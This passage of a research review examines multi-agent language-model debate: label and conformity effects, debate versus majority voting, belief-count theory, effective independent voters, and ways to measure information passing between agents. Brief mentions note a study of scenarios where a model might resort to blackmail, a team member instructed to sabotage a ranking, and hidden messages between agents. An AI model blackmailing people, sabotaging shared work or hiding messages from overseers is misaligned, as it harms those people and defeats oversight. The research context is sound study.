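This calculation applies a rate from one study to another with different questions and group sizes. It also works less well for Qwen. If 65.4 per cent of switches were settled early, as in Qwen3.5-9B, Choi's result for Qwen2.5-32B on medicine implies an early split of about 52 to 47, closer to even but still in the peer's favour. Timing may therefore be only part of the answer, though the two models are from different generations of Qwen.

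Prompts that invite revision could add to the effect of timing. Choi's instruction to consider the other agents and provide an updated response may influence an agent mainly while it writes, when it has to address its peer's view. Before that, the instruction might influence the agent less than the words "your most recent opinion" do. If the instruction worked equally strongly from the start, it could explain the conflict only if Batra's prompts invited revision less strongly. But the prompts may well have been similar, because Batra and colleagues based their procedure on *Debate or Vote*.

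The two studies also differ in their units and questions. An average shift in logits can come largely from cases where one answer is so far ahead that the label doesn't change which answer the agent gives, whereas Choi's gap is based only on the answers agents gave. Two thirds of Batra's questions concerned values or safety, while all of Choi's tested knowledge or reasoning. *Who Flips?* counted changed answers, so the own-label effect is unlikely to exist only in probabilities. But that study compared an own label with no label. Own and peer labels could both make a text more persuasive than an anonymous one, so the result doesn't show which label is stronger.

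A direct test of the timing explanation, which nobody appears to have run, would apply Batra's label swap to Llama-3.1-8B with Choi's prompt and record the model's preferred answer before and after the reasoning.

### Do agents conform more to copies of themselves?

Debate prompts rarely mention that an agent's peers are copies of the same model. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether mentioning it makes a difference, on 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answered a question alone. If it answered correctly, it got the question again in a new prompt in which seven scripted participants all gave the same wrong letter. The researchers counted how often the model adopted that letter.

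In one version, the prompt told a Qwen model, for example, that it was a Qwen model and that some participants were Qwen models like it, while others were GPT models. A label beside each answer gave the participant's model family. Other versions divided participants into AI assistants and humans, or into arbitrary blue and green groups.

| Labels in the prompt | Wrong majority in the model's own group | Wrong majority in the other group |
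|---|---|---|
| Own model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI assistant or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Blue or green group | 16.4% | 4.2% |

Without group labels, models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time. A same-family label raised this by 3.1 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), while a GPT label lowered it by a statistically significant 6.4 points. The rise becomes significant if Llama-3.2-3B is excluded, but the researchers identified that model as an outlier only after seeing the results. The evidence that models discount peers from another family is therefore stronger than the evidence that they place extra trust in peers from their own.

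The colours had at least as much effect as the model families, so a shared group name seems to matter more than any real similarity between the models. No peer was a copy of the model, was labelled as one, or gave any reasoning, and the model could not see its own earlier answer. The experiment therefore compares how much weight a model gives to different peers, and its results are compatible with either side of the conflict over self and peer labels.

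Labels also affected what happened when one of the seven participants gave the right answer. When the wrong majority shared the model's family and the correct participant was labelled as GPT, the model adopted the wrong answer 21.6 per cent of the time, more often than when the majority was unanimous. When the correct participant was from the same family, the rate was 15.5 per cent. In a debate between models from different developers, naming the developers could therefore cause one model's correct answer to make another more likely to adopt the wrong one.

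Most of these effects shrank when Soffer and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering. Conformity without labels fell to 6.7 per cent. It was 8.1 per cent when the majority was labelled as the same family and 4.7 per cent when it was labelled as GPT, and neither rate differed significantly from the unlabelled one. Including a correct participant labelled as GPT no longer backfired noticeably. This is further evidence that a label's effect can depend on whether researchers record the answer before or after the model reasons.

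The choice of baseline also matters in experiments like these. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026), agents shared a limited fish stock, and telling them that their relations with one another were neutral led to different results from not mentioning relations at all. A model may therefore still have assumptions about the other participants when the prompt has no labels. Soffer and colleagues, for instance, suspect that their models assumed unlabelled participants were human.

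### What remains after the labels are gone

A model may recognise its own writing without a label. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured five chat models' entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, as they read replies to the same 20 prompts. Every model had lower average entropy on its own replies than on those of the other four. For Llama-3.1-70B, this held even when its replies appeared in the user's turn or without any chat formatting. The version of Llama without chat training showed no such difference.

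The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit of entropy) in models with about 70 billion. An agent in Choi's debates could not have used it to identify its own replies, because replies from copies of the same model are just as predictable to the agent as its own. In a group of different models, though, each agent might be able to tell its own reply from the others. G. and Lindsey did not test whether a model gives more weight to answers in text it finds predictable, so it is not known whether recognizing its own reply would bring back any bias.

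Choi and colleagues also tested label removal only in groups made up of copies of one model. In their mixed groups, the copies had different assigned roles, such as doctor, psychologist and programmer. Removing the labels reduced the gap on medicine to between 0.055 and 0.083 in these groups, and to between 0.024 and 0.036 for the same models without roles. This small difference could be due to chance, or agents might partly recognise the style of their own role. G. and Lindsey found that Llama-3.1-70B was most certain about text written in the role it was currently playing.

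The layout of a conversation can also reveal who wrote a reply. In Du and colleagues' debate code, only the peers' replies arrive in a user message. Deleting words such as "your opinion" would not remove this difference, so a developer who wants anonymity would have to put all the replies into one message. In later rounds, agents may also identify themselves by mentioning "the other agent" or defending an earlier calculation.

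Hiding who wrote a text can also hide useful information, such as a peer's track record. Choi and colleagues tested for this loss of information in groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents answering medical questions. When labels were removed, the share of disagreements in which agents adopted the doctor's answer fell from 52.2 to 34.8 per cent, and the share in which they adopted the general assistant's fell from 64.3 to 42.9 per cent. Both fell by a third, so removing labels did not reduce trust in the doctor disproportionately. However, agents had not favoured the doctor even with labels, and the two roles were about equally accurate alone, at around 80 per cent, so the labels did not mark a real difference in expertise.

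## Is a debating group more accurate than a simple vote?

Du and colleagues introduced a debate procedure in 2023 and reported that GPT-3.5 agents using it were more accurate than a single agent on arithmetic, factual questions and biographies. But a majority vote on the answers that several agents give before any debate also tends to beat a single agent. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues compared debate with that vote on seven question sets, using five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and, separately, five of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy averaged over both models was 67.0 per cent for a single agent, 71.5 per cent after two rounds of debate, and 74.7 per cent for the vote. Further rounds lowered the debate average.

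Qwen's part of this gap came entirely from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 per cent and debate 76. On the other six question sets, the two were nearly equal, with the vote at 73.2 per cent and debate at 73.4. With Llama, the vote was still about 2.5 points ahead of debate on those six.

Some of debate's early advantage may have come from the program that scored the answers. When Choi and colleagues extracted Qwen's answers to school maths problems with the method of the 2023 study, debate was 75.3 per cent accurate and the vote 67.0 per cent. When they told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, the vote was more accurate, at 94.0 per cent against 88.7 for debate. With the earlier method, debate had probably given agents extra chances to produce an answer the program could read.

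### Why debate could leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their result with the first version of their belief-count model. After each round, an agent adds 1 to an answer's count for every reply that gave that answer, including its own.

Let p be the agent's chance of giving the right answer, A the total of its counts and n the number of replies it reads. Since an answer's chance is its share of the total, the count for the right answer is pA. If the agents it reads also have an average chance p of being right, it can expect np right replies, so its expected chance after the exchange is

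(pA + np) / (A + n) = p

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. It can rise or fall in any one debate, but on average it does not change.

Suppose three copies each have a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so the chance p that a copy answers correctly is 0.6. Each copy then adds the three replies to its counts. On average, 1.8 of the replies are right, which keeps the chance at (3 + 1.8)/(5 + 3) = 0.6. If all three are right, the chance rises to 0.75, and if all three are wrong, it drops to 0.375.

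The theorem is about each agent's accuracy, and the group's vote can get slightly worse even when each agent stays equally accurate. In this example, a vote on the first answers is right 64.8 per cent of the time, and a vote after one exchange is right 64.2 per cent of the time. After the exchange, all three agents have updated on the same replies, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

The proof rests on four assumptions:

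- An agent's answer is a random draw, with chances proportional to its counts.
- Every reply adds the same amount to the count for its answer, however good or bad its reasoning.
- Only the replies change the counts, so the agent does not check anyone's working or think further about the question.
- The agents it reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is.

The assumptions of equal weight and no checking fail if an agent can recognise a good argument, though the other two assumptions can still hold. If right replies in the example add 1.5 and wrong ones add 0.5, because right answers tend to come with better arguments, each agent's expected chance of being right rises from 0.60 to about 0.68 in one round.

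Later papers build this into the model. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for the agent's own critique of what it has read, and shows that belief in the right answer drifts upwards if the critique tends to favour that answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gets the same drift by weighting replies with a confidence score that is usually higher for right answers. Hu and colleagues (2025) proved that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. The two theories start from different assumptions, so both proofs can be correct, although *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes them as "seemingly opposing".

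The assumption that peers are equally likely to be right fails in groups of unequal models, but unequal ability alone does not help the group. A weak agent that reads strong ones improves on average, but if all agents read one another and have equally large totals, the strong agents lose as much on average as the weak ones gain.

The theorem's predictions hold only roughly for real agents. In Choi and colleagues' debates, individual accuracy was mostly flat from round to round, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4 to 40.5 per cent over five rounds. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that debate improved little on a vote with Qwen2.5-3B, as the theorem predicts, but that it had a growing advantage across rounds with the newer Qwen3-4B. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o adopted right answers somewhat more readily than wrong ones, but its majority vote was no more accurate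 after debate than after reflection.

Agents that favour right answers can still lose accuracy if they are usually right to begin with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives the condition. If a wrong agent becomes right with probability g in each round, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability h, a round raises average accuracy only when accuracy starts below

g / (g + h)

With g = 0.3 and h = 0.1, the threshold is 75 per cent. Agents that start at 50 per cent accuracy would rise to 60 per cent, but agents that start at 90 per cent would fall to 84 per cent, because far more of them start with a right answer and could switch to a wrong one. The formula treats g and h as fixed, but in practice they depend on how many peers are right.

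### Three agents with one effective vote

A vote corrects errors only to the extent that agents are wrong on different questions. Batra and colleagues measured this as a number of effective independent voters, meaning the number of fully independent voters that would correct errors as well as the actual group does. For three agents it is

3 / (1 + 2r)

where r is the correlation between the agents' correctness. When r is 0, one agent's being right tells you nothing about the others, and the group has 3/1 = 3 effective voters. When r is 0.25 it has 3/1.5 = 2, and when r is 0.9 it has 3/2.8, or about 1.07.

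By this formula, n agents count as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent agents, where r is the correlation between any two of them. The formula, which *TRACE* (2026) credits to Ladha (1992), is an approximation that assumes every pair of agents is equally correlated. However many agents are added, the group can't count as more than 1/r independent agents. If r is 0.25, ten agents count as about three, and no group can count as more than four.

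Batra and colleagues compared three rounds of debate with a vote on the same agents' first answers and with a reflection control. They also counted cases of wrong unanimity, in which all three agents gave the same wrong answer. The last column covers groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous.

| Model | Accuracy, debate minus first vote | Wrong unanimity, debate minus reflection | First majority's answer won |
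|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points (not significant) | +7.4 points | 73% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points | 83% |

Even these small gains overstate the advantage of debate, because each group wrote twelve answers during a debate and the vote counted only the first three. The accuracy and unanimity figures cover only questions on which the program could read every agent's answer. Unreadable answers were most common in the first round, so counting them as errors would have disadvantaged the vote.

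A longer run had twelve rounds and 600 questions. After the last round, 94 to 99 per cent of the groups that had first disagreed were unanimous if they had debated, compared with about 36 per cent if they had reflected. On the questions with a known answer, the three debating agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, and the reflecting agents as 1.70 to 2.10.

A figure near one means that the group's final agreement is about as much evidence as one agent's answer, so anyone who treats it as three separate confirmations will be too confident. The group may still be more accurate than one agent was at the start, because three agents that pooled their knowledge perfectly would also end up right and wrong together.

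Wrong unanimity also matters because disagreement is a useful sign that an answer needs checking, and debate removes it. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) measured how fast this happens in panels of model judges that discuss their verdicts. Before the discussion, the judges were unanimous on only 25 per cent of candidates, and 16 per cent were close enough for one vote to change the majority. After one round, only two such cases remained. Replacing any one judge's vote with the result of an execution test at that point did not change the majority in any of 2,037 instances, so reliable outside evidence came too late to affect the outcome.

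### How a shared misconception spreads

According to Choi and colleagues, Estornell and Liu showed in 2024 that debates often converge on the majority's opinion even when it is a common misconception. Suppose three copies of a model each independently have a 70 per cent chance of accepting the false statement "Bats are blind". All three will accept it in 34 per cent of cases and exactly two in another 44 per cent, so a majority vote will be wrong 78 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a single agent. Voting makes the answer that was most likely at the start even more likely to be chosen, so it improves accuracy only if that answer is right.

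In the 44 per cent of cases with a two-to-one split, the vote is wrong but one agent has the right answer. In a debate, that agent reads the wrong answer twice, each time with supporting text, while the other two each see their own wrong answer repeated by a peer. If the dissenter switches to the wrong answer, the next round's input no longer contains the right one. An agent can then recover only by working out the right answer again when every answer in its prompt is wrong.

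This can happen without any persuasive argument. Suppose that in every round each agent copied the previous answer of a randomly chosen group member, possibly itself. Among groups that started two to one and were unanimous after three rounds, the initial majority's answer would win about 73 per cent of the time. Batra and colleagues measured 73 per cent for Llama and 76 per cent for Qwen, close to what blind copying would produce. Only Gemma, at 83 per cent, favoured the majority clearly more often.

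### Do mixed groups escape?

If a mixed group shares fewer misconceptions than a group of copies, it will have a lower r and more effective voters. But a simple vote by the mixed group would benefit too, so a gain over a group of copies is not enough to show that debate itself helps.

Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting in 80 teams of three different small open models. Each team either debated for three rounds or took a majority vote on nine independent answers, three from each model. Debate averaged 88.4 per cent accuracy and the vote 89.4, a difference of 1.04 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). Debate was more accurate in only 83 of the 320 combinations of team and task, although many of the rest were ties.

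Mixed teams overturned 63.7 per cent of wrong first majorities, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of copies. Perhaps a wrong majority in a mixed team often consists of two weaker models outvoting a stronger one, which is easier to reverse than an error that copies share. Even so, taking nine independent answers corrected at least as many mistakes without any exchange. The teams' accuracy depended on how capable their members were, not on how much they differed.

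Giving copies of one model different personas is an easier way to diversify a group, but in the same study it made debate less accurate. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.3 points on the three question sets with room for improvement. Very different personas also lowered accuracy, though by less, so using personas at all seems to have been the problem.

The best evidence in favour of discussion comes from models that are stronger and differ more in ability. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four drawn from a pool that ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents talked freely for four rounds and then voted. Each benchmark had 100 questions, and in the last column a question counts as solved if any member could answer it.

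| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Vote after discussion | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Discussion scored higher than a simple vote on all five benchmarks. A lead of two or three points is only two or three questions, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, discussion doubled the vote's score. A simple vote is a poor method for teams like these because it counts a weak model's answer as much as a strong one's. The best single model scored higher than the discussing team on all five benchmarks, though by no more than two points on four of them.

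Pappu and colleagues report that teams fall 6.3 to 41.1 per cent short of their best member, but they measure this against a score higher than any actual member's. That score, shown in the last column, is what a team would get if it chose a correct answer whenever at least one member had one.

Experiments on ranking tasks suggest that teams waste expertise because their members tend to compromise. In one, four agents (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini or both) ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and one agent had NASA's reasoning. The team's error was 79 per cent larger than the expert's, and 82 per cent larger when the others were told who the expert was. In one transcript, the expert explained that a portable heater should rank low because spacesuits control temperature, and another agent proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse,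 and so did larger teams. However, compromising also protected teams against a member instructed to sabotage the ranking, because it diluted that member's advice too.

### Counting the cost

Many comparisons still give debate more computing than the method it is compared with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine published studies of multi-agent systems to see how the results change when the other method gets more computing. The groups scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines that draw several answers or match the group's budget, and they scored lower on average in all eight studies with such a comparison. Groups beat a single answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they no longer won once the single model could draw several answers. In a new test with an open model on MMLU-Pro, debate scored 1.5 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens.

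A single agent told to reason at greater length can be more accurate than a debating group on some tasks, but not on others. Bertalanič and Fortuna told one Qwen2.5-7B agent to work carefully, try several approaches and verify its answer. On a hard selection of MMLU questions, it got 66.7 per cent right using 619 tokens per question, while ten debating copies got 60.7 per cent right using 17,401. On GSM-Hard, debate did better, scoring 58.8 per cent to the single agent's 43.5 per cent.

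Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if all agents receive the same prompt, their messages cannot contain evidence about the answer that was not already in the prompt. Discussion may still help a model use that evidence better, but so may extra attempts. Messages can add evidence only when agents start with different information. For example, if three agents each see a different coin toss and have to say whether the total number of heads is odd, they need all three results to know the answer.

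When evidence is split among agents, they must share what they hold and combine it correctly for debate to help. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested split evidence on a task with four options. Debate was more accurate than a pool of independent answers that used less compute, but less accurate than guessing or a placebo with mismatched messages.

### Proposed repairs

The martingale theorem suggests that debate will improve if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tried treating the majority answer as the right one. In one version, agents that agreed with the previous round's majority kept their answers, and in another, agents adopted the majority answer 30 per cent of the time. With Qwen2.5-7B and two rounds, these rules raised average accuracy from 73.3 to about 76.3 per cent, slightly below the 76.9 per cent achieved by a simple vote. Keeping every right answer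 fixed once it appeared beat the vote by a wide margin, but this requires knowing the right answers in advance.

*Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a step called TrueMAD, in which each agent writes advice to every other agent about that agent's reasoning before any of them revises. Standard debate doesn't assign anyone to find the error in a particular reply. With four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B and five rounds, adding this step raised the accuracy of the group's majority answer from 29.6 to 34.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 52.9 to 56.7 on GPQA-Diamond, and from 76.5 to 78.0 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

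The advice also made agents more selective. In standard debate on AIME, a wrong agent was 0.85 times as likely to become right as a right agent was to become wrong. With the advice, it was 1.96 times as likely. By the formula above, a round therefore helps when starting accuracy is below 66 per cent, up from 46 per cent without the advice. Bao and colleagues also gave other groups the same number of extra model calls, for general notes or for criticism of their own work. Agents with targeted advice were 2.6 and 3.2 points more accurate on average than these groups, so the extra calls alone do not explain the gain.

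But the main results don't include a simple vote for comparison. Answering one question takes 68 model calls with the advice and 20 in standard debate. A vote on 68 independent answers might be as accurate as debate with the advice.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, left the language models unchanged and trained a small controller, DEAR, that selects which peers' replies each agent reads and sets how randomly the agent samples its next answer. With Qwen3-8B, DEAR averaged 72.3 per cent on four maths sets, compared with 65.3 for standard debate, 65.2 for a plain vote and 66.6 for a vote on 16 answers. On four other question sets, DEAR scored 73.7 per cent, compared with 65.5 for standard debate, 68.2 for the plain vote and 66.9 for the vote on 16 answers.

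The evidence for this repair is stronger than for most, because DEAR beat the 16-answer vote while using 46 per cent as many tokens on maths questions and 64 per cent as many on the others. But DEAR was trained on questions with known answers, an advantage the votes lacked. All the methods also used personas, which lowered accuracy in Ferreira and colleagues' tests, so a vote without them might have scored higher. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. DEAR again beat other forms of debate, but they did not compare it with a vote.

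An agent may be able to judge which peers are reliable even when it cannot judge their arguments. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), the agent first sees only its four peers' replies to five earlier questions and writes a profile that names the most reliable peer. It then receives the new question, the peers' answers and its profile. On GPQA, a trained Qwen3-4B got 55.0 per cent right alone, 42.5 per cent when it saw the peers' answers without their history, and 70.0 per cent with the profile. When it could also read the peers' reasoning, it did slightly worse with the profile (77.5 per cent) than without it (82.5 per cent).

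The GPQA test had only 40 questions, so each was worth 2.5 percentage points. The design also guaranteed one strong peer, Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 90.0 per cent alone. Qwen would have done better by adopting that peer's answer to every question. Zhou and colleagues also tested the danger of relying on reputation by having the historically reliable peer give a wrong answer and an unreliable peer give the right one. In this test, Gemini 3 Flash was the agent reading the profiles, and it lost more than 40 per cent of its accuracy.

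## How can the information passing between agents be measured?

Neither a group's accuracy nor its agreement shows how much its members learned from one another. Accuracy can stay the same when corrections and new errors cancel out, and two copies of a model can give the same answer in nearly the same words without communicating. The number of effective independent voters measures how much agents' errors coincide, but not whether messages caused this.

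A measure of information flow has to isolate the part of an agent's later output that depends on what a peer sent and can't be predicted from the agent's own past.

### Mutual information and transfer entropy

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, written H. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

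Let X be the answer that one agent sends to another, Y the second agent's last answer before reading it, and Y′ the second agent's next answer. The mutual information between X and Y′ is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y′:

I(X; Y′) = H(Y′) − H(Y′ | X)

The vertical bar means "given". Mutual information is symmetric, so it has no direction. As Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, pointed out, it also fails to separate information that two systems exchange from information they share because of a common history or common inputs. Schreiber's alternative, transfer entropy, is the information that X gives about Y′ to someone who already knows Y. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) gives the simplest version, which looks back only one step:

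T(X → Y) = H(Y′ | Y) − H(Y′ | Y, X)

Suppose two agents answer many yes-or-no questions. They always give the same answer as each other, say yes half the time, and never change their answers. The first agent's earlier answer, X, then removes all uncertainty about the second agent's later answer, Y′, so the mutual information between X and Y′ is 1 bit. But the second agent's own earlier answer, Y, also removes all of that uncertainty, so X adds no information and the transfer entropy from the first agent to the second is 0.

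Suppose the agents' first answers, X and Y, are independent coin tosses, and the second agent adopts the first one's answer in half of their disagreements. They disagree half the time, so the second agent's next answer, Y′, differs from Y a quarter of the time. Given Y alone, Y′ therefore has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Given both X and Y, Y′ is certain when the agents agreed and has 1 bit of entropy when they disagreed, which averages 0.50 bits. The transfer entropy is the difference, 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits.

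In the second case, the mutual information is only 0.19 bits and the agents agree 75 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent in the first. Both measures therefore rank the two cases in the wrong order. But a transfer entropy of zero does not prove that the second agent ignored its peer. The agents never disagree in the first case, so the record can't show what the second agent would have done if they had.

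Real text messages have too many possible values to estimate these probabilities by counting. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) estimates them with a language model instead. The model predicts a speaker's next words with and without the other speaker's earlier words, and the difference in log-probability is the transfer entropy. In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, transfer entropy averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to listener and 0.05 in the other direction.

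A high figure does not necessarily mean that the listener was persuaded, because knowing a question makes any reply to it easier to predict. More flow is not always better, either. In 133 counselling sessions, Goodall and colleagues measured 1.62 bits per token from therapist to client in low-quality sessions and 0.76 in high-quality ones. They did not test the measure on teams of agents.

### When a common cause looks like a message

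Transfer entropy can be positive even if no message passes between the agents. *Causality Networks* (2014) gives an example in which a hidden signal reaches one process after one step and another after two, so the first appears to drive the second. Among agents, the hidden signal could be a document that one agent reads in the first round and another in the second. Suppose the document contains a yes or no, which each agent reports once it has read it, and the second agent guesses at random until then. The transfer entropy from the first agent to the second is a full bit, although the second never saw the first's answer.

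Copies of one model have a common cause, their shared weights, even without a shared document. Suppose the model has a 90 per cent chance of saying yes to half the questions and a 90 per cent chance of saying no to the rest. One copy answers each question once and another answers it twice, with no communication and no memory. The first copy's answer still helps to predict the second copy's second answer, because it is further evidence of which answer the model favours. The transfer entropy from the first copy to the second is about 0.09 bits, all of it due to the shared weights.

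An analyst can remove this error by running each question many times and calculating the transfer entropy separately for each one, but cannot do the same for causes that nobody recorded. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (2026) describes methods that can flag a link as possibly due to a hidden common cause, but they do not recover the hidden process.

Transfer entropy can also miss real influence. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, studied a row of cells that each update according to their own state and their neighbours' states. In some regions the cells settle into a repeating cycle. A cell's own past then predicts its next state almost perfectly, so the transfer entropy from its neighbour is close to zero, even though changing the neighbour would change the cell. An agent that keeps an answer only because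 a peer repeats the same argument every round could look uninfluenced for the same reason.

Lizier and Prokopenko conclude that transfer entropy measures how well a source predicts an outcome, and that measuring a causal effect generally requires changing the source. Replacing or deleting a message therefore gives stronger evidence of influence than any statistic calculated from an unaltered transcript. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this approach to agents that exchange internal states instead of text. In each of its 1,000 pairs of examples, the receiver's own input stays the same and only a fact given to the sender changes. If the receiver's answer changes to match the new fact, the information can only have come from the sender.

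### Sending information and acting on it

Communication requires one agent to send something informative and another to act on it. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) called these positive signaling and positive listening, and showed that positive signaling can occur without positive listening. They trained pairs of small neural networks, which were not language models, to play games in which each could send a symbol before choosing an action. The payoffs changed every round, so knowing what the other player planned to do would have helped.

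The agents' symbols rarely had much effect on the other player, although the agents appeared to communicate because their symbols predicted their own next actions. Changing the symbol had almost no effect on what the other player did in 89 per cent of games with two actions per player and 99.9 per cent of those with eight. The mutual information between an agent's symbol and its own next action was 0.20 in the two-action games, and it was still 0.20 when the researchers trained the agents with every symbol replaced by a random one before it reached the other player. The symbols predicted actions only because the same network layers produced both. With separate networks, the mutual information fell to 0.03.

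A language model agent generates its message and its answer from the same weights, and often in the same reply. So even if the message accurately reflects the agent's reasoning, that is not evidence that another agent used it.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the listening half by asking how an agent would have acted if its peer had done something else. For a peer's message m, an agent's possible answers a, and everything else in the agent's input s, their measure is

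influence = Σ p(a | m, s) log₂ [p(a | m, s) / p(a | s)]

The sum runs over the possible answers. The term p(a | s) is the agent's average probability of giving answer a across the messages the peer might have sent, weighted by how likely the peer was to send each. Suppose an agent choosing between A and B gives B a probability of 0.6 after the actual message and 0.3 on average. The influence of the message is then 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.7), or about 0.28 bits.

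The average of this over messages is the mutual information between the message and the answer, with the rest of the input held fixed. A tendency shared by the two agents can't produce a positive value, because only the message varies. Jaques and colleagues had to hold fixed both what their agents could see and the agents' internal memory. This is easier with language model agents, because their earlier text is normally all in the prompt.

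Influence can matter even when it is rare. In these experiments, which also used small networks trained on games, an agent's influence was above its average in fewer than 10 per cent of time steps. A measure averaged over a whole conversation could easily miss those steps. It would also give the same value to a message that corrected an agent as to one that misled it to the same degree.

The measured effect of a message depends on what replaces it. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested replacements for sentences in a model's own reasoning, in scenarios where the model might resort to blackmail. Sentences resampled from the same model at the same point had much larger effects than handwritten sentences or sentences from other models, which had little effect. This may be because text that doesn't fit its surroundings is easy to ignore. The fairest replacement for a peer's message is therefore probably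 another message that the same peer could have sent.

*Compared to What?* (2026) adds that any change to a prompt can be worded in many ways, each with its own effect, so one reworded message cannot measure the effect of, say, disagreement in general. Testing several replacements for the same message helps with both problems. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) recalculates each decision under seven conditions, including the partner's real message, the same text attributed to the agent itself, two kinds of filler, and no message. Blocking attention to a message, as Batra and colleagues did, needs no replacement text but can miss some of the influence.

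### Tasks that require a peer's facts

Researchers can also design a task so that no single agent has all the facts needed to find the right answer. Psychologists have studied human groups this way since the 1980s, using hidden-profile tasks. Each member receives a private fact and some shared facts that favour a wrong option. To identify the right option, the members must combine their private facts.

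*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. The options are a town reached by a bridge, a town reached by a tunnel, and a hill. The facts that all four agents share make both towns look better than the hill, where a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. Each agent also knows something the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a large fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out both the bridge and the tunnel.

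Across 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, agents were right 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1 per cent in groups and 98.1 per cent alone with all the facts. Larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents gained less from discussion. Groups of three improved by 34.8 percentage points and groups of seven by 0.6, though most of these comparisons used only five to seven tasks.

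The agents mostly failed to mention their private facts. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 3.7 per cent in ordinary discussion and 92.6 per cent when the program added everything each agent knew to its first message. They scored 80.0 per cent when each agent instead had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Nobody told these agents that their information differed.

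A newer test, *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), uses contracts, company filings, medical papers and software code. It reduces each problem to a minimal set of facts, all needed to support the decision. Averaged over eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, success fell by 22.9 percentage points when these facts were split among several agents instead of given to one. It fell by another 19.9 points when agents had to find their facts in the source documents.

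Task selection probably makes the gaps in both studies look somewhat larger. Of its generated tasks, HiddenBench includes only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them. TeamGym includes only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the facts. TeamGym's gap may be smaller because it used newer models, had a coordinator question each agent, or had no shared facts chosen to mislead.

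Park and colleagues also edited finished transcripts and regenerated only the final decision. On 44 tax problems, some agents had source documents to read but none of the necessary facts. Removing these agents' messages raised the success rate from 21.2 to 68.9 per cent, even though the messages containing the necessary facts were present both times. When the same agents had no documents, removing their messages made no clear difference. A group can therefore receive every fact it needs and still fail because of what some members write.

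### Finding where the information is lost

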